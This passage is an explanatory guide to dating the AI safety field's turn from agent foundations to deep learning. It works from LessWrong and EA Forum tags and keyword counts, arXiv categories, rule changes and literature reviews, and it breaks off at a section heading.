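# Dating shifts in a research field's focus from forum posts, papers, grants and hiring

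## What a shift in research focus is and which records show it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, and especially how to make very capable systems pursue the aims their builders intend, a problem called alignment. In the early 2010s, much of the field's technical work was mathematics and philosophy about idealised agents, known as agent foundations. Most of it now concerns trained neural networks. The date of this shift from agent foundations to deep learning depends on what counts as a shift and which records one uses.

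The best-known programme for agent foundations dates from late 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein listed its open problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The list includes decision theory (how an agent that is part of the world it acts on should choose) and logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted). A person can work on either with pen and paper. Deep learning, the method behind present-day AI systems, adjusts the strengths of the connections in a many-layered neural network until its outputs fit a large dataset.

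Most of the evidence comes from four sources. LessWrong is a public web forum where people discuss reasoning, AI and other topics. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a smaller, curated forum for alignment research. arXiv is a free online repository where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to the announcement of the new name, its support for AI safety began in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

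### Four meanings of "the field moved"

When people say that a field moved to a new subject, they may mean that a researcher wrote the first work on it, that the number of works on it (the count) began to rise, that its share of all works in the same record and period began to rise, or that established researchers who had made their names on the old subject switched to the new one. These events can happen years apart. In the strict sense, a focus shift is a lasting change in the share.

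Take an invented field of theorists, ten of whom have worked in it since before Year 1. Call them the veterans.

| Year | All papers | Papers on neural networks | Share | Veterans working mainly on neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 120 | 6 | 5% | 0 |
| 6 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0 |
| 7 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 6 |

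The first paper on neural networks appears in Year 2. The number of such papers starts to climb in Year 4, but only because the whole field has tripled in size. Their share of all papers stays at 5% until Year 6, and six veterans switch to the topic in Year 7. Suppose each of the six writes two papers that year. If those twelve papers had been on theory instead, the share would still have reached 34% (68 of 200), so newcomers account for most of the shift.

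The onset of a shift is the first period in which the share has left its earlier level, by a rule that the analyst states in advance. Most reasonable rules would put the onset in the table at Year 6. A lag is the time from one dated event or series to another. In the table, the lag from the first paper to the onset is four years. Analysts often measure from a technical milestone instead, and the choice of milestone changes the lag.

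Real counts have the same weakness as the invented ones. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched bibliographic databases and found that research activity had increased markedly since 2015. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review of 172 papers, dates the start of regular publication on value alignment to around the same year. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers thirteen leading AI conferences from 2000 to 2024, reports that publication sped up after 2015 in all five subfields it compares. A rise beginning in 2015 would be expected in nearly any AI subject, so it may reflect the boom in AI more than the priorities of safety researchers.

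*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that academic AI preprints on arXiv grew by about 44% in 2024 and a further 33% in 2025, or about 92% over the two years. A subject whose academic preprints grew by 50% over the same period would have a rising count but a falling share.

To see established researchers change subject, one has to follow particular people, and MIRI is an unusually well-documented case. On 4 May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team, three people, would spend most of their time for at least a year on a new agenda about advanced machine learning systems. It cited recent progress in deep learning as the reason. Dating the shift by this announcement puts it in 2016.

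According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the institute reduced its focus on the machine learning agenda during 2017 because the work had proved less tractable than its other research, and the researchers who had been working on it moved on to other projects. An outside reviewer had thought the pivot to that agenda a mistake when MIRI announced it, but after looking through the published work concluded, in the *2018 AI safety literature review and charity comparison*, that the change of direction had been smaller than expected and that most of the output was still agent foundations. The announcement therefore gives a date for a change that barely shows in the publications. MIRI's researchers did decide to change direction, but by the strict definition this wasn't a focus shift even within MIRI.

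### From a conversation to a conference paper

Suppose a researcher decides to study neural networks. She talks it over with colleagues and writes a forum post. She applies for a grant, a funder awards it, and she hires an assistant. They post a preprint on arXiv, and some months later a conference accepts the paper. Most of these steps leave an item in some record, and each record can serve as an indicator, a countable sign of where attention is going. The time between her decision and the item is the record delay, which varies by record.

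A shift in focus begins in conversation, which leaves almost nothing to count. Acknowledgements occasionally mention these conversations. The May 2016 post, for example, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano with many of the initial ideas and thanks several others, including Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, for discussion. The thinking behind the agenda is therefore older than the post, but outsiders can't tell by how much. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) dates the paper that set out the agenda in full to 27 July, twelve weeks after the post.

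Twelve weeks is a short delay. MIRI's 2014 agenda did not appear as a book chapter until 2017, so a bibliography built from books would date it more than two years after the institute first circulated it. Citations come later still. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* describes a fall in citations to recent papers and gives as one possible explanation that work published after 2020 has not yet had time to collect them.

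The way a dataset is compiled can add a further delay. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, and found that the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019. They suspected that this was because they had built the arXiv collection by adding papers by hand to a list compiled in 2020. When they trained a classifier to find alignment papers among arXiv's AI submissions, the drop disappeared and the arXiv count rose about as fast as the forum's.

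The order from conversation to conference is a plausible hypothesis that an analyst has to test against dated items. It may not hold. For example, a funder may decide that a subject matters and then look for people to work on it, so the award precedes the posts. Researchers at a company need no grant and can go straight from a conversation to a preprint.

A shift in focus can show up in hiring without ever showing up in papers. From early 2017 MIRI increasingly withheld its results, and its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) says that the institute had no plans to distribute the technical details of its newer projects any time soon. Outsiders could still see the recruiting. The *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* asks for software engineers, particularly ones with machine learning experience. The 2018 update describes a search for alternatives to gradient descent, the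 procedure that trains neural networks, with much of the code in Haskell, a language that few machine learning researchers use. An analyst who saw only the advertisement could easily have misclassified the work as deep learning.

Besides differing in delay, the records differ in who contributes to them. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tends to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. If theorists mostly use the forum and experimenters mostly use arXiv, a count of posts will date the turn to deep learning late and a count of arXiv papers will date it early, even if everyone publishes on the day they finish. A few prolific people can also account for much of a count. Of the 988 articles in the foundations group of that dataset, Stuart Armstrong's name is on 154, Scott Garrabrant's on 95 and Abram Demski's on 94. If one of them had taken a year off, the yearly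 count would have dipped with no change in anyone's interests.

Peer-reviewed literature covers even less of the field. Juric and colleagues, who worked from bibliographic databases, note that a considerable amount of interesting work in the field is never published in a reviewed outlet, and that some of it exists only in blog posts and their comments.

### What to fix before counting

Before counting anything, an analyst needs to settle the field's boundary, the definition of the subject, the time unit, the denominator and the rule for dating the shift. Each choice can move the date by years, and the running question includes examples of most of them.

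Which shifts a dataset can show depends on where it draws the boundary of AI safety research. Juric and colleagues drew it with search queries, which they tuned until about 90% of a sample of the results belonged. The queries cover eleven areas, from AI ethics and privacy to reward hacking (a system earning its reward in a way its designers did not want), but not agent foundations. Their data leaves out most agent foundations work, so it can't show a turn away from it. Kirchner and colleagues started instead from existing bibliographies of alignment work and from the Alignment Forum. They sorted the articles into five clusters by similarity of text, and foundations was the largest. Their boundary is more useful for dating the field's turn, though it leans towards the people who post on that forum.

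Two of the five clusters could count as "deep learning", and whether the subject leads the foundations cluster in the data up to March 2022 depends on whether both are included. One, with 567 articles, covers systems that act in an environment and typically learn by trial and error. The other, with 593, covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. Together they have 1,160 articles, more than the 988 in the foundations cluster, but the language-model cluster alone has fewer. Kirchner and colleagues say that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

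Ready-made labels don't remove the difficulty. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, traced the topics of AI papers on arXiv and found that those tied to the repository's category for neural and evolutionary computing had become less prominent since the 2010s, even though neural networks came to dominate the field in those years. MIRI's 2016 agenda was mostly theory about machine learning systems. It counts as part of the turn if an analyst defines the subject by the kind of system studied, but not if the analyst defines it by method and looks for experiments on trained networks.

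The length of the time periods limits how precisely a shift can be dated. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) divides 257,000 AI papers published since 1990 into periods that are five years long, except for the last. Deep learning was a niche theme in 2010–14, well developed but with weak links to the rest of AI, and by 2015–19 it was both well developed and central. This is solid evidence of a shift, but the shift could have happened at almost any time in the decade. MIRI's machine learning agenda started and shrank within about twenty months, so it would not show up as a shift if it fell within a single five-year period. Short periods can contain too few documents to give a stable share. In a quarter with four posts, one post more or less on the subject changes its share by 25 percentage points.

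A subject's measured share also depends on the denominator. Klinger and colleagues found that AI papers made up 20% of arXiv uploads in the first half of 2020, after very rapid recent growth. If a subject always accounts for 5% of AI papers, its share of arXiv rises from 0.1% to 1% as AI grows from 2% to 20% of arXiv, even though its share of AI research has not changed. The choice of denominator can also favour some approaches over others. Belfiore and colleagues built their collection from papers with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "data science" in the title or abstract. Any paper that mentions deep learning there is included, but a paper on expert systems, an older approach that encodes human experts' rules, is included only if it also uses one of those phrases.

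The dating rule turns the finished series into a year, and it is the easiest of the five to adjust afterwards. In the invented field, requiring a share above 10% gives Year 6, and requiring a third of all papers gives Year 7. Both rules are defensible, so an analyst who has already seen the table can choose whichever one supports their argument.

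## Counting posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Forum posts are the easiest record to start with. They are public and dated, and a researcher can publish one on the day she has the idea. Turning them into a series means downloading the posts, removing duplicates, deciding which ones are on the subject, counting those by month, and dividing each count by the total number of posts that month. Deciding which posts are on the subject causes the most trouble, because much of the LessWrong archive predates the tags that sort posts by subject.

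### Getting the posts

LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum run on the same software. It accepts queries in GraphQL, a language in which a program names the fields it wants and receives only those. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* includes a sample query for each post's title, date, score, number of comments and author, though parts of the tutorial no longer match the site. An analyst can try a query in the browser and then send it from a script.

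The server limits how much it returns. A user paging back through old comments got an error at around the 2,000th. LessWrong also documents a newer, simpler interface, whose lists stop at 100 items. A script that requests everything may get only the newest posts, so it is safer to request a short range of dates at a time and compare the total with an independent copy. *lesswrong 260509*, a public copy from May 2026, has 45,933 posts with full text, scores and authors. It has no tags and leaves out shortform, the brief notes that users publish outside the main list of posts.

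The dates also need checking. The earliest post in that copy is dated 2005, several years before LessWrong existed, because the site imported older writing. On the EA Forum, a user who downloaded the whole archive found a post from 1972. He also found a break in the data in late summer 2014 and started his series after it.

Every Alignment Forum post is also a LessWrong post, as the LessWrong team explained in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), so adding the two sites' counts together counts some posts twice. Suppose LessWrong has 100 posts in a month, 30 of them about AI, and 15 of those also appear on the Alignment Forum. The AI share is 30%, but an analyst who adds the two sites' counts would get 45 out of 115, or 39%. The simplest solution is to download only LessWrong and mark the posts that also appear on the Alignment Forum.

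Some posts appear on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. For example, a summary of both forums for 26 September to 9 October 2022 appears on each site with the same timestamp but a different score. An analyst has to compare titles, authors and dates to find these duplicates.

A separate series for the Alignment Forum is still worth having, but the forum is curated, so its monthly count partly reflects what members choose to include. The forum's opening was also a venue change, which needs a separate correction.

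### Tags, and how old posts got them

According to LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page, the team introduced tagging on 21 March 2020 with a single tag, for the coronavirus, because posts about the pandemic had grown to half of all new posts by the middle of that month. (If these came on top of the usual posts, the number of new posts doubled and every other subject's share halved, even though people wrote about it as much as before.) The team added more tags on 22 April as an experiment, warning that it might delete some. Only moderators could create tags until 9 July, when the team let users create them too.

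The large change came on 28 July, when the team published *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* and asked volunteers to help label the whole ten-year archive. Less than four weeks later, the team announced in *Tagging Progress at 100%* that the labelling was done.

The 100% referred to posts with more than 25 karma, the score a post receives from readers' votes. There were 4,735 of these when a user checked the progress bar during the campaign. A post counted as finished once it had one tag, so a post about neural networks tagged only "Rationality" was complete. Posts with lower scores were outside the campaign, although volunteers could still tag them. One user pointed out that some old posts with very active discussions had never reached 25.

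A threshold of 25 was also stricter for early posts than for later ones. An upvote in the forum's early days added one point. By 2020 a regular upvote from most long-time users added two, and a strong upvote added more, but the team had not recalculated the old votes. A team member estimated that 25 points in the early days were worth roughly 50 in 2020. The campaign therefore covered a smaller and more select share of the early posts.

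The table uses invented numbers to show how this can distort a series. The true share of posts about AI is 30% in both years.

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts about AI | 300 | 300 |
| Posts above 25 karma | 200 | 600 |
| Posts about AI above 25 karma, all with the AI tag | 60 | 180 |
| AI tags divided by all posts | 6% | 18% |
| AI tags divided by posts above 25 karma | 30% | 30% |

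An analyst who divides the number of AI-tagged posts by the number of all posts would wrongly find that interest in AI had tripled. Applying the same karma threshold to both counts removes the error in this example. With real data, some error would remain, because 25 karma was harder to reach in the early years and the posts that reached it may not be typical. Taking the top fifth of each year's posts by karma is fairer than using a fixed score.

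The other problem with tagging in hindsight is that volunteers could overlook a tag that applied. In 2020 a user noticed that "That Alien Message", an old post he considered part of the AI safety canon, had the tag for AI boxing (keeping an AI confined) but not the broader one for AI alignment. A team member agreed that it should have both and explained that a missing tag on an older post mostly meant that nobody had considered adding it yet.

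Gaps like this make a subject's early share too low, so its growth looks later and steeper than it was. Hindsight can also make a subject seem to start too early, because a volunteer who knows that language models became important may look for forerunners and tag a passing remark from 2012. For the turn from agent foundations to deep learning, missing tags are probably the greater problem. Much of the work on agent foundations predates 2020, and if the tags miss a lot of it, its decline will look smaller than it was.

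Two records help to measure how much tags added later distort the counts. The history page of a tag, such as the one for the AI Alignment Forum's *Wiki/Tagging*, lists who applied the tag to each post and roughly how long ago, so an analyst can separate tags applied at the time of writing from those added years later. A user's *Rudimentary Categorization of Less Wrong Topics* dates from September 2015, so hindsight about the field's later development could not have shaped its view of the archive.

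Newer posts are tagged more reliably. Any user can add an existing tag and vote on its relevance. Moderators make sure that almost every post has at least one of the core tags, a handful of broad categories such as AI, Rationality and World Modeling. In January 2023 the team announced in *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* that a language model had begun tagging posts too, through an account named TagWrong. Posts had previously gone untagged for many hours, which made them hard to filter. The team said that it might extend this to more tags, but that most tags had been applied too inconsistently to old posts to train the model, and that it could not tell whether an untagged post had been judged irrelevant or never checked.

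The core tags are fairly dependable from late 2020 onwards, but the narrower ones, which the running question needs, are much less so. The AI tag covers all of AI and machine learning, so a proof about idealised agents and an experiment on a language model both receive it. In August 2026, LessWrong's list of tags showed 20,017 posts under AI, 345 under Agent Foundations, 590 under Decision theory, 1,240 under Language Models and 1,493 under Interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks). These totals overlap because one post can have several tags, so an analyst should group the tags for each side and count every post once per group. The natural denominator is the number of posts with the AI tag, since that removes the effect of changes in how much the forum discusses other topics.

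### Keywords and changing names

Searching the text is an alternative to using tags. A keyword search applies the same rule to a post from 2010 as to one from 2025, and it does not depend on which posts volunteers had time to tag. The forums' own search runs on a separate system from the query interface, so it is easier to download the full texts and search them locally.

Keyword counts can mislead because the terms people use change over time. Early posts on LessWrong often discuss "friendly AI", while later ones discuss "AI alignment" or "AI safety". The AI Alignment Forum's description of its AI tag lists all three among the common terms in the area. A count of "alignment" alone would start low and rise as the new name caught on, which would look like the arrival of a new subject even if people were writing about the same problem at the same rate.

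Tag counts can also mislead because tags get renamed. *Core Tag Examples* calls the core tag "AI Alignment". The tag was later renamed "AI", and a user asked in *Why is there no tag for AI alignment or AI safety?* where the alignment tag had gone. The reply was that the AI tag was the alignment tag, and that the shorter name fitted the page better. At that time the software could not give one tag two names. The tag's edit history also shows that a moderator reversed a name change on 17 October 2022. By August 2026 the tag list again included "AI Alignment", separate from "AI" and with eight posts. An analyst who counted only that tag's posts would conclude that LessWrong has hardly ever discussed alignment. The same list had two tags for information theory, with 91 and 159 posts, whose names differed only in a capital letter.

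On the EA Forum, posts tagged "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022, and then posts tagged "AI safety" replaced them. The user who found this pattern did not know the reason for it and suggested merging the two tags. That seems right, because counting them separately makes it look as if one subject ended and another began within a few months.

The terms used for deep learning have also changed. A search for "neural network" will miss a post about chatbots that only uses the word "LLM" (large language model), and a count of "LLM" starts from zero because the abbreviation is recent. LessWrong has separate tags for GPT, ChatGPT and language models in general. The analyst should list synonyms for each subject, including old ones, before looking at the results, then count a post once if it contains any of them. Reading a sample of posts from each period, both matches and non-matches, will show how many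 the list gets wrong. An error rate of 20% in every year has little effect on the date of a shift, but a rate that falls from 40% in 2012 to 10% in 2022 can produce an apparent shift by itself.

The word "alignment" also has several meanings. In the game Dungeons & Dragons, a character's alignment is its moral outlook, as a post on the linguistics blog Language Log points out. LessWrong has a tag for "Internal Alignment (Human)", which has nothing to do with machines. The Language Log post also counts research publications that contain "alignment" and, to allow for the growth of the literature, compares them with publications that contain the ordinary word "results". For 1970–74, about 200,000 publications contained "results" and 19,000 contained "alignment", a ratio of 10.5 to 1. If that ratio falls in later years, use of "alignment" is growing faster than the literature as a whole. Forum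 analysts can use the same method when they are unsure of the total number of posts, as long as the comparison word appears in a steady share of them.

### The rise of AI posts in 2022

The clearest change in LessWrong's tags began around April 2022, when the monthly number of AI posts rose sharply while the numbers for most other core tags stayed about level. The LessWrong team reported this in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, published around the start of October that year, and added that no core tag had accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021. The team's graph included every post with a karma of zero or more, and the AI share was even larger with a higher threshold.

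The team proposed several causes. In April Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a bleak post, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, and a little while later another, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Google's large language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out at about the same time as the first post. Programmes that recruited and trained people, such as SERI MATS and Refine, were also starting to produce full-time alignment researchers.

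These are plausible guesses, but monthly counts can't separate them because many of the events fall too close together. *AGI Ruin* came too late to explain the first jump. The recruitment programmes would have brought new authors, while Yudkowsky's posts and the new models could have prompted existing users to change subject. A separate count of posts by people who had already posted before 2022 would show how much of the rise came from a change in who was writing.

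Some people may also have left the site. One commenter wrote that he now read almost none of the AI posts and visited less often. Another, who found them distressing, had hidden the AI tag and come close to blocking the site. If such people stop writing about other subjects, the AI share rises even if no one writes more about AI. The number of posts under other tags suggests that this effect was not large in 2022, though it could have grown later.

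The team was worried enough by the change to act on it, which makes the later data harder to interpret. It commissioned Duncan Sabien to turn the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, into a series of posts over about a month, which added to the Rationality count. In January 2023 it changed the front page so that posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling ranked as if they had ten more karma, for every user who had not set their own filters. More people would then have seen those posts and voted on them, so from that date a series that uses karma partly reflects the team's policy.

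The April 2022 rise has limited value for dating a turn from agent foundations to deep learning. It shows when a forum about reasoning became largely a forum about AI. Such a turn would happen within posts tagged AI, so it could have come before or after April 2022 without changing the team's graph.

*From Paperclips to Bombs* is a narrower study that covers only the AI discussion, although it examines a different division. It measured how LessWrong posts about AI risk described the danger, and found a statistically significant shift towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, with a smaller effect after GPT-4 the following March. Most authors wrote about the full range of risks, which is good evidence against a split into camps. But new arrivals could also write about the full range, so this doesn't show how many of the older authors changed their emphasis.

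### The EA Forum and the story of waves

According to a popular story, effective altruism began with global poverty, particularly malaria bed nets, and then abandoned it for the far future and AI. In July 2023 an EA Forum user tested this story on the forum's posts from September 2014 to June 2023.

The data did not support the claimed shift. Posts about AI safety began to rise around autumn 2021, years after the shift was supposed to have happened. The share of posts about global health and development rose slowly over the whole period. The median post tagged longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now) was older than the median post on global health. The analyst tentatively concluded that concern about AI had joined the older causes without replacing them.

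A serious difficulty, which the analyst himself flagged, is that the average number of tags on a post rose from 1.6 in September 2014 to 3.9 in June 2023. When taggers attach more tags to everything, the share of posts with any given tag goes up even if nobody's interests change. A subject that appears on 10% of posts when the average is 1.6 has about 6% of all tags. To keep that 6% when the average is 3.9, it would have to appear on about 24% of posts. The share of posts on global health could therefore rise slowly while its share of attention fell. Many early posts also had no tags at all. The EA Forum had run its own campaign to fill such gaps, and a user commenting on *The EA Forum Editing Festival Has Begun* observed that old posts often lacked tags that had not existed when people wrote them.

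In another reply, a commenter questioned whether the forum was the right place to look. She thought the shift from poverty to extinction risks had been strongest among people far from the movement's core, while the core, which the forum mostly reflects, had always cared about both. She expected surveys of priorities and donations to show a clearer shift. This seems a fair criticism of the test, although it applies the popular story to a different group of people.

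An earlier analysis by another user also found little change in the mix of posts since 2016, apart from a peak in animal welfare in 2018–19 and signs of a rise in AI. It sorted tags into the forum's own categories. A reader objected that these put nuclear war and pandemics under "catastrophic risks", separate from "long-term risks", and that merging the two would make the long-term share much larger. Merging them might not have changed the trend, but it would change the date given by a rule that requires a subject to pass a fixed share.

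In a follow-up with data on 2023, the first analyst found that AI safety became the most frequent topic in March 2023 and remained so. The shift on this forum therefore dates to autumn 2021 if measured by the start of the rise, or about a year and a half later if measured by when AI safety took the lead.

### Weighting posts, and the most prolific authors

A plain count gives a two-line question the same weight as a forty-page research report. Weighting posts by karma, comments or length is supposed to correct this, but each weight changes what the series measures.

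In the follow-up on 2023, AI safety was the EA Forum's leading topic by number of posts, but it came third by both comments and total karma, behind posts about the community and about building the movement. The movement had just been through a series of scandals, including the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of its main donors. Nearly everyone had an opinion about those, while few readers can comment usefully on a technical result. Karma and comments therefore reflect what readers want to discuss more than what researchers work on, so the plain count of posts is usually the better guide for dating a shift in research.

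Comments are also unevenly spread. In the May 2026 copy of LessWrong, half the posts have four comments or fewer and about a quarter have none, while the longest thread has 2,001. In a series weighted by comments, that one thread counts as much as a hundred average posts. Post length is less uneven, with a median of 577 words and a mean of 1,324, but weighting by length favours people who write long posts over people who write many. Karma has the additional problem that old votes were worth less.

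None of these weights removes the distortion from prolific authors. In the same copy of LessWrong, the five most prolific of the 6,581 authors wrote 4,401 posts, almost 10% of the total: Eliezer Yudkowsky (1,048), Zvi Mowshowitz (989), Jeff Kaufman (921), Stuart Armstrong (811) and Katja Grace (632). On the EA Forum, EA Japan posted more than any other account in 2023, and "Effective altruism in Japanese" was among the fastest-rising topics in the second half of that year.

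Prolific authors distort a count of people less than a count of posts. For each quarter, the analyst divides the number of people who wrote at least one post on the subject by the number who posted at all, so an author with thirty posts counts once. The analyst can also recalculate the series based on post counts without each of the most prolific authors in turn. If removing one person moves the onset by a year, the date reflects that person's habits. Both checks are weaker for the early period, because 1,510 posts in the LessWrong copy have no author, and some of those are old imports.

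## Counting papers on arXiv and at conferences

Forum posts under-represent experimental work, most of which appears on arXiv, so dating the turn to deep learning also means counting papers. The steps are the same as for posts. Every arXiv paper has a subject label from the day it appears, but these labels are a poor guide to what the paper is about. Other ways of choosing papers lead to errors that can change from year to year.

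### What an arXiv category records

arXiv sorts papers into categories with short codes. The ones that matter most here are cs.AI (artificial intelligence), cs.LG (machine learning), cs.CL (computation and language) and stat.ML (machine learning, within statistics). Authors choose a primary category when they submit a paper. They may also cross-list it, which makes it appear in the listings of other categories, though arXiv's help page *Crosslisting articles* advises that more than one or two cross-lists are rarely appropriate. Volunteer moderators with expertise in the subject check each submission before it becomes public, and they can move it to another category or add and remove cross-lists.

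So a category mostly records which readers the authors and moderators wanted to reach. The definitions in arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* do not match the subjects needed for the running question. cs.AI excludes machine learning, language, vision and robotics, which have their own categories, and includes expert systems, theorem proving and planning. cs.LG covers robustness, explanation and fairness, but also applications of machine learning to other problems. An experiment on the safety of a language model could go into cs.CL, cs.LG, cs.AI or cs.CR (security). Agent foundations has no category, and a paper on it could reasonably go into cs.AI, cs.GT (game theory) or one of the two categories for logic.

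The same category can also attract different work over time. Klinger and colleagues matched each topic in AI research to the category where it was most over-represented, then tracked each topic's share over time. Topics tied to cs.AI, which lean towards older symbolic methods, lost share. Those tied to stat.ML fell slightly from the mid-2010s, while those tied to computer vision and cs.CL grew quickly. The neural computing category also declined during the neural network boom, which fits this pattern. They suggest this happened because researchers developed many deep learning techniques in areas such as vision and language, and presumably filed the papers there.

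Cross-listing causes a further problem. Klinger and colleagues started from cs.AI, cs.LG, stat.ML and the neural computing category, which together had 139,000 listings but only about 89,000 different papers. An analyst who adds up the categories counts the average paper about 1.6 times. Removing duplicates corrects the total, but a category's share can still change because cross-listing habits change. Suppose authors post 1,000 AI papers a year, 100 of them with cs.AI as the primary category. If 200 others are cross-listed to cs.AI in one year and 500 in a later year, the category's share rises from 30% to 60% even if research topics stay the same.

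Some categories have also merged or started late. cs.NA, for numerical analysis, is now an alias for a mathematics category, and cs.SY, for control systems, is an alias for an engineering one. When arXiv opened its quantitative finance section in December 2008, it had already added roughly 1,700 cross-listed and reclassified articles, so a search finds "quantitative finance" papers from before the section existed. An analyst can still use categories for the denominator by counting each paper that lists at least one of the four main AI categories once. Deciding which of those papers are on the subject requires a different method.

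According to *Availability of submissions*, arXiv assigns a paper's identifier, which contains the year and month, when it announces the paper. A paper submitted at the end of December can therefore have a January identifier, and moderation can lengthen the gap. For a monthly series, the submission date of the first version is better than the identifier.

### Rule changes that break the series

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. A position paper argues for a view or a programme of research and need not report new results. Moderators had previously admitted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. It quotes arXiv's explanation that language models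 had made papers without new results quick to write, and that computer science had seen an especially large increase in submissions. The Decoder reported that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

The change can distort a share because it doesn't affect ordinary research papers. Research agendas like those MIRI published in 2014 and 2016 could easily count as position papers. If reviews and position papers make up a larger share of theoretical work than of experimental work, the rule lowers theory's share. Suppose a typical month has 100 alignment papers on arXiv, 20 theoretical and 80 experimental, and eight of each are reviews or position papers. If all sixteen disappear, theory falls from 20% of the papers to 14% (12 of 84) in a single month. Some of the missing papers will appear after peer review, with submission dates months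 later than they would otherwise have had.

The safest correction is to remove reviews and position papers from every year of the series, including the years when arXiv accepted them freely. Otherwise the analyst should end the series in October 2025 or treat the two periods separately.

Several smaller changes followed in 2026. Since January, an institutional email address alone no longer qualifies a new author to submit. Since 11 February, submissions have had to be in English or include a full English translation. Physics Today covered this rule when arXiv was receiving roughly 24,000 submissions a month. In May, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated work. arXiv's scientific director described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that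 do not exist. arXiv also limits how many papers an author may submit each month.

None of these rules is aimed at a particular subject, but they could still affect a subject's share of papers by changing the total. If a flood of low-effort papers inflated the total number of AI papers up to 2025, any subject that attracted few of them lost share, and would regain it as the new rules took effect. An analyst should mark the date each rule took effect on the graph and be suspicious of any jump that coincides with one.

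### Ways to select the papers

Researchers commonly find the papers on a subject by category, by keyword, by citation, or with a classifier, a program that sorts papers after learning from examples or following written instructions. Most studies combine these methods. Klinger and colleagues, for example, found the terms that were unusually common in the four AI categories, then searched the rest of arXiv for papers that used those terms heavily.

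A keyword search is easy to repeat, but its errors are hard to see. Juric and colleagues wrote their queries for Scopus, a commercial database of academic literature, and reused them on Web of Science, a similar database, and Google Scholar. They tuned the queries to reach 90% purity, which does not measure how many relevant papers the search missed. Their query for value alignment requires the words "artificial" and "ethics" as well as "value alignment" or "alignment problem", so it would miss a technical paper on alignment that never mentions ethics. They counted papers up to the end of 2019 but collected the data on 26 January 2020, when the databases may not have finished indexing papers from 2019. If so, the count for that year is too low.

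*Methodology*, which documents a 2025 review of technical AI safety research, describes a broader search. The reviewers took every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and added all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. A search on the word "alignment" also returned papers about indexing sequences, which they had to filter out. A list of researchers catches papers that avoid the usual vocabulary, but it limits the series to people who are already known, and the list has to change as the field does. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but its yearly editions can't serve as a time series because the reviewers attribute part of the growth to having looked harder.

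Citation searches, often called snowballing, start from a few known papers and follow their references. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, combined this with a keyword search. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers that used terms for AI together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then narrowed the results with words about designing, training, operating or removing a system. They had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates, and snowballing from 11 influential papers added 117. They screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and kept 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

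Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review carefully maps a field that looks quite different from the one on the Alignment Forum. The largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers. The smallest of the eight types of risk is undesirable behaviour, which includes corrigibility (whether an AI system allows people to correct it), a topic that MIRI's theorists worked on. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search on 1 November 2023 and left out most of arXiv and all of the forums, as they acknowledge. Their review is therefore useful for dating the growth of peer-reviewed safety engineering, but much less useful for dating a turn away from agent foundations.

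Snowballing also biases dates towards earlier years. A paper's references are nearly all older than the paper, so following them backwards adds almost nothing after the newest starting paper. Following citations forwards finds later work but misses recent papers that nobody has cited yet. Citation links are also a weak sign that two papers share a subject. In the Kirchner dataset, the alignment papers on arXiv cite 1,679 other arXiv papers that the collectors had not counted as alignment research. When Klinger and colleagues tested a citation-based selection, they reduced this problem by keeping only papers with more than one citation link to a sample of 10,000 AI papers.

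### Kirchner and colleagues' map, and the false decline after 2019

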